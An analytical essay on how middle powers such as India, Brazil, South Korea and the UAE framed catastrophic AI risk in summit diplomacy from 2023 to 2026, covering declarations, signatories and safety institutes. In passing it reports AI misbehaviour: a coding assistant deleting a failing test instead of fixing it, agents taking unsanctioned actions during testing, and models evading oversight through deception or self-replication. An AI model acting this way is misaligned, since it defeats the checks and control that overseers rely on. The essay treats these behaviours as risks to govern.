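# How middle powers have framed catastrophic AI risk in summit diplomacy, 2023–2026

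## Middle powers, catastrophic risk and how to read a summit text

Since November 2023, governments have met at four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The series began in Britain with a warning that the most advanced models could cause catastrophe. By the February 2026 summit in India, most of the agenda concerned access to the technology, economic growth and national control. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, but most of the governments at the summits represented other countries. Many of them lead what diplomats call middle powers, which are states with real influence but no superpower status. These states bear the risks of models they did not build and cannot switch off, but they also fear having to do without those models.

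In the autumn of 2026 a group of mostly middle-power leaders called for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. India, Brazil and South Korea were absent from the first list of signatories. How much to read into that absence depends on what a signature is worth at such meetings, and on what these countries had already signed at the four summits:

- Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023: the AI Safety Summit, which Britain called to discuss dangers from frontier models.
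- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024: the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain organised together and where companies made safety pledges of their own.
- Paris, 10–11 February 2025: the AI Action Summit, with France and India as co-chairs and a much wider agenda.
- New Delhi, February 2026: the AI Impact Summit, the first in the Global South (the political label for developing countries), as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

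The summits' names have shifted from "safety" to "action" to "impact". In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) interpret this shift as a move away from governance and towards innovation and national champions. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of a middle power. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that some scholars rank states by material and military strength, others look at regional influence or conduct in multilateral bodies, and some go by how a country describes itself. The boundary between middle and great powers is just as unclear, since some lists of great powers include India and occasionally Brazil.

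Writers on AI use the term "middle power" more narrowly. The analyst Anton Leicht applies it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how people use the model. They set the frontier threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation, which they take from a Californian statute. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general models below that threshold, so both countries still count as middle powers. The choice of definition matters most for Brazil, which a test of economic advancement would exclude even though its legislators are moving ahead of several G7 members on AI.

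South Korea easily fits either version. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and Korean firms also lead in the memory chips that AI processors need. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) separates countries embedded in the AI supply chain from countries mainly exposed to AI's effects. South Korea clearly belongs to the first group, and Brazil seems closer to the second.

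India is harder to classify. It has an enormous market and a large technology industry, yet it relies deeply on American or Chinese technology, as Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) points out, and its government also claims to speak for countries far poorer than South Korea. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) qualifies through its money and computing power rather than its population. *Sovereign AI* (2025) groups it with Saudi Arabia as an example of a state-led path, with Arabic-first models and government-controlled cloud services. Schwab and colleagues include the UAE among their twenty jurisdictions but leave Saudi Arabia out. The omission is weak evidence about Saudi Arabia's importance, since they chose the sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages their researchers could read.

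### Which dangers count as catastrophic

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of very large-scale harm through misuse or loss of control. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists both intentional misuse and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

Misuse means a person does harm with a model that works as asked, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Loss of control means AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Schwab and colleagues include in this category systems that resist oversight or repeatedly improve themselves.

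Misalignment is a possible cause of loss of control. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. This is usually a nuisance, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. It can lead to catastrophe only if the system is capable enough and hard enough to stop. Perfect alignment with users would not prevent misuse, because the model would also help a user who intends mass murder.

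The distinction between misuse and loss of control has practical consequences for middle powers. Restricting who can use a model is an obvious defence against misuse, but it most hurts countries already waiting for access. It offers much less protection if a developer loses control of a system inside its own data centre.

Nearer harms such as bias, invasion of privacy and job loss differ from catastrophic risks, though they are no less real to the people who suffer them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control among the malfunctions and labour-market disruption among the systemic risks. It does not cover bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects, which the previous edition did. Job losses could be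 vast in total, but they come from widespread ordinary use rather than from an attacker or a runaway system. Cyberattacks can be either nearer harms or catastrophic risks, because the same skills serve a petty fraudster and someone trying to shut down hospitals. A bare reference to "cybersecurity" therefore does not show which of the two a government has in mind.

The evidence has also changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks, based on research published before December 2025. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. These events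 do not amount to loss of control in the full sense, where there is no clear way to regain it, but the February judgement can no longer be relied on to describe current systems.

### How governments make a summit text

The host country circulates a draft and revises it as delegations ask for changes, so the wording may be almost fixed by opening day. Papers from the European Union (EU) show this timetable unusually well. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that member states finished voting to endorse the Paris text on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The copy sent to delegations the next day still began with participants from "XX countries", with the number not yet filled in (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

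A year later, on 10 February, EU delegations received a revised New Delhi text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which listed the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C". The final version, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), adds little more than tidier grammar and a list of names, so the summit mainly had to settle who would sign. As it closed, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80: "We are just trying to maximize the number" (AFP dispatch in Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*, 2026).

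Endorsement is a political act and creates no legal duty. In the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), EU officials filed the Seoul texts under "approval of a non-binding instrument", and they used the same label for Paris and New Delhi. Because the texts aren't binding, most of their meaning lies in small differences in wording. At Bletchley Park governments wrote "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". In New Delhi they mostly "take note of" initiatives, which commits them to almost nothing, and they used the word "voluntary" ten times. Phrases such as "as appropriate" or "respecting national sovereignty" are often concessions made to win a signatory's agreement, though an outsider can rarely tell whose.

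A host that wants eighty signatories has a reason to remove any sentence that one of them would refuse. This is part of Chatham House's complaint about the New Delhi summit, which its commentary calls too crowded a platform to produce a meaningful agreement on governance.

A government's signature therefore shows less about its position than it seems to. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text, yet the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said during the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A name missing on the first day is even harder to interpret, and it is weak evidence of opposition until the government explains itself or signs later. Britain did not sign the Paris statement because it could not agree on all parts of it, the prime minister's office said, according to The Wire. China did not sign the Seoul declaration but later signed in Paris, as *From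 Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, and India's government later announced in NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* that more countries had joined its own text. A government may also be missing because it was not invited or because its internal clearance came too late.

### Four questions for any text

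Readers can compare summit texts with one another and with leaders' speeches on four points: the harm named, the parties held responsible, the action requested, and the promises made to countries without frontier AI.

A summit text might include this invented sentence: "We recognise that advanced AI may bring serious risks, encourage developers to test their models, and will work to widen access to computing power."

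The sentence describes the harm only as "serious risks", which could mean an engineered pandemic or a biased hiring tool, so two governments that disagree about the danger can both sign. It places responsibility on developers and doesn't mention the governments that oversee them. The action is testing, but "encourage" leaves developers free to decline, and nobody outside the company has to see the results. The sentence also promises computing power to countries without frontier AI, but doesn't specify how much, who will pay or by when. Even so, "will work to" is firmer than "encourage", so the sentence makes a stronger commitment to access than to testing.

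Suppose that delegations changed the opening to "AI systems may escape human control" and wrote that they "will require" developers to give independent testers access before release. They could leave the promise of computing power unchanged. A summit text can include both a warning about catastrophe and an offer to poorer countries, so if the warning disappears, someone has chosen to drop it or failed to insist on it.

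### Development, sovereignty and equity

Framing means presenting an issue so that one problem, one responsible party and one remedy stand out over others. Middle powers have framed AI mainly in terms of development, sovereignty and equity, often in the same speech. Any of these frames can displace catastrophic risk from a text, but can also give a government its own reason to care about that risk.

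In the development frame, the problem is missing out on growth, and the remedy is to build data centres, train people and adopt AI quickly. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of national AI strategies in Africa, found this emphasis in every country it examined. Nigeria links AI to its aim of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda presents itself as a continental hub. Risk generally came second, and attention to safety was uneven and mostly focused on the near term. This can happen when a ministry puts growth first, even if it isn't hostile to safety. But the development frame can also give governments a reason to care about safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and slow adoption, so a government that wants AI in its hospitals has a reason to care whether the models are safe. The argument is stronger for everyday reliability than for catastrophe,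 since people may keep adopting a product while a rare danger grows.

Governments that frame AI in terms of sovereignty treat dependence on other states as the problem. Sovereign AI means models, data or computing power that a country controls itself or can rely on without another state's permission, but the term is used loosely. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies selling "sovereign" clouds and language models to governments as a service. Governments that adopt this frame may fear losing access to a powerful model while giving little thought to what the model could do. That fear gained some basis in June 2026, when the US government briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models, as Winter-Levy recounts. Governments can also cite sovereignty to oppose outside inspection.

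Yet the same worry can also lead to concern about catastrophic misuse. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, so a state that loses access may be unable to protect its infrastructure. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) finds middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity for similar reasons. But national capability addresses only part of the danger, because a country that can defend its networks still has no say over whether a foreign developer keeps control of its AI systems.

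Equity differs from development because it is comparative. A country could grow richer with AI and still fall further behind others, or have no voice in the rules. At the Paris summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power over AI sits "in the hands of a few" and that the world risks dividing into "haves" and "have-nots", according to the text published by the United Nations. Treating unequal access as the only problem makes wider access the only remedy and leaves out the danger of the systems themselves. But exposure to risk can be unequal too. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) points out that some AI risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Vaishnaw combined concerns about access and risk, mentioning both thresholds for dangerous capabilities and fair access to computing power and data.

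Sharing AI widely can conflict with preventing its misuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are among the cheapest ways to share the technology, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge their value to users with few resources. They also warn that developers cannot recall these models after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. A government that asks for openness on grounds of equity is therefore asking for something that makes misuse harder to prevent, and few summit texts address that conflict directly.

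## Bletchley Park, 2023: developing countries sign a warning of catastrophe

Britain chose to focus the first summit on two dangers from frontier models, misuse and loss of control (*Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). On the opening day, 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration that named both. The signatories included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye and the UAE. Not all ten count as middle powers (Rwanda is too small on most definitions), but none was home to a leading frontier developer, so for them the warning was mostly about other countries' companies.

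### One sentence on catastrophe

The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophe in a single sentence, in its fourth paragraph. Governments wrote that the most significant capabilities of frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The word "catastrophic" does not appear again in the text the UK government published, and "existential" does not appear at all. The first three paragraphs cover opportunities in fields such as health, education and food security, and then everyday harms such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content, which the signatories called "critically important".

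In a later passage on developing countries, the signatories noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and said they would "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" to help these countries build AI capacity. They named no sum of money, amount of computing power or date. This language is also weaker than that on frontier risks, where governments "resolve" to cooperate. Separately, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

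Signing committed these countries to very little. The declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on whoever develops frontier AI, so a government with no such company had almost nothing to do under that clause. It also calls for shared research, better testing and national policies that could differ with "national circumstances". A minister who cared mainly about farms and hospitals could sign without giving anything up, so the signatures are weak evidence that these governments shared Britain's fears. They do show that ten governments with little stake in the British agenda were willing to call catastrophe possible.

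A smaller group went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a plan by ten countries, the EU and the main AI companies to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security and public safety. South Korea and Singapore took part. The list of participants does not include India, Brazil, Indonesia, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, the three African signatories or China. They may have declined or not been invited. The participants planned to share test results, if it was safe, with countries where companies would deploy the models, and to help developing countries build their own testing capacity. Until then, most of the developing countries that had signed the warning would depend on others to assess how serious the danger was.

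### What the ministers said

Speeches show what each government thought the problem was more clearly than signatures do. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, told the opening plenary that AI was "the next big opportunity". He described harm that social media had already done. Governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation, he said, which led to "the toxicity, misinformation and the weaponisation that we see on the internet today". He wanted platforms and developers to be legally accountable for harm to users. He also asked for countries without frontier AI to have a share in making the rules, which he said should belong to "a coalition of nations rather than one country or two countries".

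Chandrasekhar's speech, as reported in ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), does not mention loss of control, though he was due to join a session that day on misuse, including biological and cyber attacks. He took a firmer line on regulation than India would as host in 2026.

Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, 'Bosun Tijani, described AI as a chance "to create ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence" for global development, and added that AI must be developed in a safe, ethical and inclusive way. He wanted access for countries like his own, but named no particular harm, held nobody responsible and requested no specific action. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* quotes only two sentences of the speech, however, so Tijani may have been more specific in the rest.

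Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control, and her group came much closer to the British agenda. It concluded that current models were fairly easy to control and posed no existential risk, but that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out such a risk from future models. The group thought governments might need to restrict or even pause some frontier development, and it worried about "bad actors" getting around the limits. It proposed nothing for countries without frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) presents these as points from the discussion, so they aren't necessarily Singapore's policy.

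The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, warned instead about overregulation by governments when he spoke at a business forum in Abu Dhabi four weeks later. He compared it to the calligraphers who had kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). His warning was consistent with the UAE's signature, because the declaration had recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

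### India's own declaration, six weeks later

India soon had a chance to help set the agenda. On 13 December 2023 it hosted ministers of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an alliance of 29 members that runs applied AI projects. They adopted GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which differs from the Bletchley text on all four points of comparison:

| | Bletchley Park, 1 November | New Delhi, 13 December |
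|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Misuse and loss of control, possibly catastrophic; everyday harms as well | Disinformation, unemployment, unfairness, threats to rights, personal data and intellectual property |
| Held responsible | Frontier developers above all | No one in particular; members act within their own jurisdictions |
| Action requested | Shared research, testing and national risk policies | Applied projects, with sustainable agriculture as a new priority |
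| Offered to countries without frontier AI | General support for capacity building | Projects to widen access to computing power, data, algorithms and software |

The New Delhi text does not mention catastrophic harm, misalignment or loss of control. It refers to the Bletchley Declaration only in a list of international efforts to which GPAI had contributed.

India was only partly responsible for the change of subject. GPAI already worked on practical projects, Japan held the lead chair in 2023, and the members adopted the text unanimously. Governments may have seen Bletchley Park as the place for frontier risk and GPAI as the place for applications, and participants at Bletchley Park had welcomed India's coming summit. But the access plan was clearly India's. The ministers wrote that they supported "the intention of India, as Lead Chair for 2024", to promote fair access to AI resources.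 Chandrasekhar told reporters that the declaration was meant to make AI's benefits available to every country, including those in the Global South, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023).

India soon had to share the forum. In 2024 the partnership joined forces with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, according to GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024).

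### Is catastrophe a rich-country concern?

Delegates at Bletchley Park already disagreed about which risks should come first. Many wanted governments to tackle current harms as urgently as frontier ones. The roundtable on AI in society, led by the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake, borrowed a term from those who put frontier risks first and called present AI an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. Some participants argued that access to data and computing power was one of the main requirements for AI safety. The Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen asked for more voices from the Global South, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

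The objection to the British agenda starts from what poorer countries lack now. In *AI in the Global South* (2023), a commentary published the day the summit opened, Chinasa Okolo pointed instead to the challenges of internet access and electricity, and urged governments to invest in local researchers and digital skills. A developing country without reliable power benefits little from a model, whether or not someone has tested the model for bioweapons knowledge.

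Developing countries also have limited money and staff time for AI policy. Rwanda, one of the better prepared African governments, had set aside about $76.5 million over five years for its entire national AI policy, Condia reports. Time that officials spend on loss of control leaves less for data protection or crop forecasting.

Another argument is that the countries that build dangerous AI systems should bear the cost of making them safe. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, counts 109 leading machine-learning models, of which 101 came from the United States, Western Europe or China and only two from a Global South country, Egypt.

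This order of priorities has lasted. *AI and the Global South* (2026), published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, focuses mainly on digital transformation, labour and industrial development. At a later summit on AI in Africa, Tijani said that African countries needed "clarity on what they want to do with AI" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs. AAI*). The disagreement is about what poorer governments should spend their time on, and none of this amounts to a denial that catastrophe is possible.

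Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), who work on the same countries, give the fullest reply in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions consume most of these governments' resources, but argue that the same conditions make advanced AI more dangerous there, and describe six ways this could happen.

Many poorer countries compete on cheap labour, and if AI can do that work, firms may move call-centre, IT and eventually factory jobs back to their home countries. In countries with frequent armed conflict, autonomous weapons and AI help with biological weapons could make wars deadlier, and rebel groups could get the technology from foreign backers or smugglers. Governments with a history of repression and weak courts could use AI for constant surveillance. High trust in technology, combined with less schooling,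 could make people easier to manipulate, and models trained mostly on Western data could push local cultures aside. Finally, a misaligned system could cause mass death.

They add that national rules would offer little protection. People could reach a blocked model through a virtual private network, which hides their location, and the data centres running it might be abroad. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated how anyone was using AI in its country. They therefore want these countries to form coalitions and press AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development.

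The objection holds as a claim about scarce resources, and it is fair to say that Britain set the agenda. The claim that frontier risk crowds out everything else is much weaker. The Bletchley text covered both kinds of harm, and signing a declaration, nominating a scientist or supporting duties on American developers takes almost nothing from a health budget. The objection has real force against setting up a national institute to test frontier models, which would cost much more. Adan (2025) goes further, arguing in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that spending on safety helps emerging economies to innovate.

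Poorer countries also need to worry about catastrophe. An engineered virus would spread beyond the country where it was designed, and a state with few hospitals would cope worse than Britain.

But the reply also proves less than it seems to. Most of the six dangers are present harms made worse, such as lost jobs and repression, so they support both sides of the dispute. The argument that poor countries are more exposed works best for disasters that leave survivors, such as a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, where the ability to recover matters. If AI killed everyone, poor countries would be no worse off than rich ones, so they have the same reason as anyone else to care about that risk.

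A vulnerable country may also have no means of changing what a company in California does. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that some of these countries do have such means. They might host data centres used for training. Workers in some of them rate model answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Governments in countries such as India or Singapore could require risk assessments before engineers there adapt open models in ways that could make them more dangerous. Rating work probably gives the least leverage, since a developer could move it to another country or have an AI system do part of it.

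Their historical argument is stronger. Developing countries helped write the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the UN climate convention, so that obligations vary with a country's resources and past emissions. The Bletchley Declaration contains a weak version of this idea, giving extra responsibility to the companies that develop frontier AI but not to the states that host them. The climate case also shows how developing countries' influence can work against safety. Some argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and Abungu and his co-authors cite India at the 2015 Paris climate talks. They ask what would happen if such countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Any proposal to slow it down would then look to them like an attempt to keep them poor.

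### A scientific report that governments advise on but cannot veto

The disagreement was partly about evidence, and on 2 November the countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio's report would summarise existing research on frontier AI, without producing new material or making policy recommendations. The absence of recommendations made it easier for governments to take part, since no finding would come with a demand to regulate.

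Ministers at the summit called on countries to nominate members of an expert advisory panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the panel's rules. Each country at Bletchley Park could nominate one person, and the UN could nominate another. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio, as chair, makes the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. Members who still disagree can ask for their view to be included in a footnote or an appendix. India or Nigeria could therefore comment through a nominee, but neither they nor the United States could veto a sentence. In the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

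India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to the panel, and Brazil also chose an academic, from the University of São Paulo. Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the UAE chose officials or government advisers, according to a list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Mexico also nominated someone, although it is not listed among the declaration's signatories. Academics may know the research better, but officials are more likely to report it to their ministries, which was also part of the panel's job.

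Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The old dispute also affected what the report covers. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from the 2026 edition, partly to avoid overlap with a new UN scientific panel. The UN panel may now be more useful to governments that care most about present harms, but they have kept their seats on Bengio's panel. The 2026 list of nominating countries still includes all ten signatories named at the start of this section, but not the United States, which had a member in July 2025.

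## Seoul, 2024: South Korea joins safety to innovation and inclusion

At the Bletchley Park summit, South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller follow-up within six months. President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) calls Korea an "important facilitator" of international talks on AI.

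The Seoul summit also added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, in *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, described the expansion of the consensus beyond safety as the "biggest achievement".

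Given its chipmakers and model developers, South Korea had less reason than Britain to keep the subject narrow. Ministers encouraged developers to use low-power AI chips. The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, then promised to share "successful cases" of such chips, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Asia Business Daily put the chips first in its headline, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. It seems fair to infer an industrial motive. But the risk language from Seoul was in places sharper than Bletchley Park's, so innovation and inclusion didn't simply replace safety as goals.

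### The leaders' declaration

Only ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text: the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kenya and Indonesia are not among them.

Leaders wrote of a "broad range of risks" but did not use the words "catastrophic", "severe" or "threshold". They recognised a "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, but only noted companies' safety pledges. They offered everyone outside the group a place in "conversations around AI governance" and a general call to bridge digital divides.

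Leaders supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, bodies like Britain's that test advanced models. In an annex, they stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Its members might share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together.

### What 27 countries wrote about severe risk

The ministers' list of signatories was much longer. The copy published in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. Compared with the first day at Bletchley Park, the list adds Mexico and New Zealand and lacks Brazil, China and Ireland, although China sent officials to the ministers' discussions. Some signatories were probably not present,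 because Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reports representatives of only 19 countries.

Governments at Bletchley Park had referred in general terms to "issues of control", but ministers in Seoul described two severe risks in some detail. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. It might also be able, or tend, to evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". The ministers also acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment. India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia thus endorsed a text about AI systems that deceive people and copy themselves without permission. However, the ministers did not repeat the word "catastrophic" from Bletchley, and they did not mention cyberattacks.

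The ministers then discussed thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards. They planned to identify these thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to define the model capabilities that could pose severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, nine months later.

The ministers' choice of verbs on safety is less encouraging. There they "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "plan". They wrote "we are committed" four times, always under innovation or inclusivity, about matters such as AI education and start-ups' access to resources. Yet those commitments had no budget or date, whereas the work on thresholds had a deadline.

 

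The statement also gave a role to countries without developers. Ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, which covers the use of models as well as their development. Kenya or Indonesia could therefore cite the text to support rules on foreign models. The promise on outside testing was narrower, since ministers spoke of promoting it for models "developed in our jurisdictions", and most of their countries had no such models.

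### Company pledges, and what Korean and Emirati firms did with them

On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes two from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and two from the UAE, the technology group G42 and the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute. Cohere and Mistral AI also signed. No company from India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya or Indonesia signed. Four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

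The companies went further than either group of governments. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them, and checks how close its models are to them. Each company also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. Each was to publish a safety framework based on these commitments before the Paris summit. The commitments are voluntary, and companies can set high thresholds because they choose their own.

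Under a clause that matters a good deal for middle powers, companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered). Companies should also share with these actors details too sensitive to publish. South Korea and the UAE qualify as home governments through their own firms, but India and Brazil would have to persuade a foreign company to count them as trusted actors.

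The follow-through was uneven. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes published frameworks from Naver and G42. Samsung published one only for AI that runs on its devices, and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one by the end of 2025.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). Naver got 10%, and only Cohere scored lower. G42's result needs some caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework. The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

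Their finding on thresholds is the most relevant to Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Outsiders can hardly tell when such a company has exceeded its own limit. The pledges did help make publishing frameworks normal practice, and legislators have since built on that. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

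### The institute network and its new name

The network that leaders had proposed began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. All except Kenya had signed the leaders' declaration.

| | Leaders' declaration | Ministers' statement | Companies with pledges | Institute network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
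| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Naver, Samsung Electronics | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | None | Yes |
| UAE | No | Yes | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | No |
| India | No | Yes | None | No |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | None | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | None | No |
| Brazil | No | No | None | No |

Brazil's missing signature would mean little by itself, but Brazil joined nothing that began at the Seoul summit. India's position is odder because it had endorsed the detailed warning about severe risks but had no part in the body best placed to measure them.

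In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and links the network's work to public trust and adoption.

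The work changed less than the name. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint guidance. The guidance covers how to choose a test, compare results between evaluators and draw out a model's full abilities, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The last point matters for dangerous capabilities because a weak test can make a strong model look harmless. Canada's institute separately argued for being open about methods while withholding sensitive details, such as data on chemical and biological hazards.

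Governments needed this kind of measurement to set a capability threshold. But the guidance explains how to test and does not specify which result should stop a release. Most of the institutes could not act on such a result anyway. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to do so.

The network had not grown by the 2026 meeting. Ministers in Seoul had wanted tests to reflect cultural and linguistic diversity, but it still had no members from South Asia, Latin America or the Middle East.

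### South Korea writes frontier safety into law

Yoon used the summit to promote a Korean safety institute, as The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported. The institute opened in November 2024 within a state research body. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, less than two weeks after impeaching Yoon, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

The law imposes three sets of duties, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Providers of generative AI and of high-impact AI, which is used in sensitive fields, have transparency duties. Operators of high-impact systems also have wider duties. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists human oversight, a plan to protect users and records of safety measures among them. Developers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout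 a system's life.

This last part is the nearest Korean equivalent to the thresholds discussed in Seoul. Ministers had talked about capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but the Korean rules start from compute, the processing power used in training, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the US International Trade Administration, the rules also include other criteria, such as state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Officials can check a compute figure more easily than a capability if the developer discloses it, but a dangerous model could be trained with less compute and fall below the threshold.

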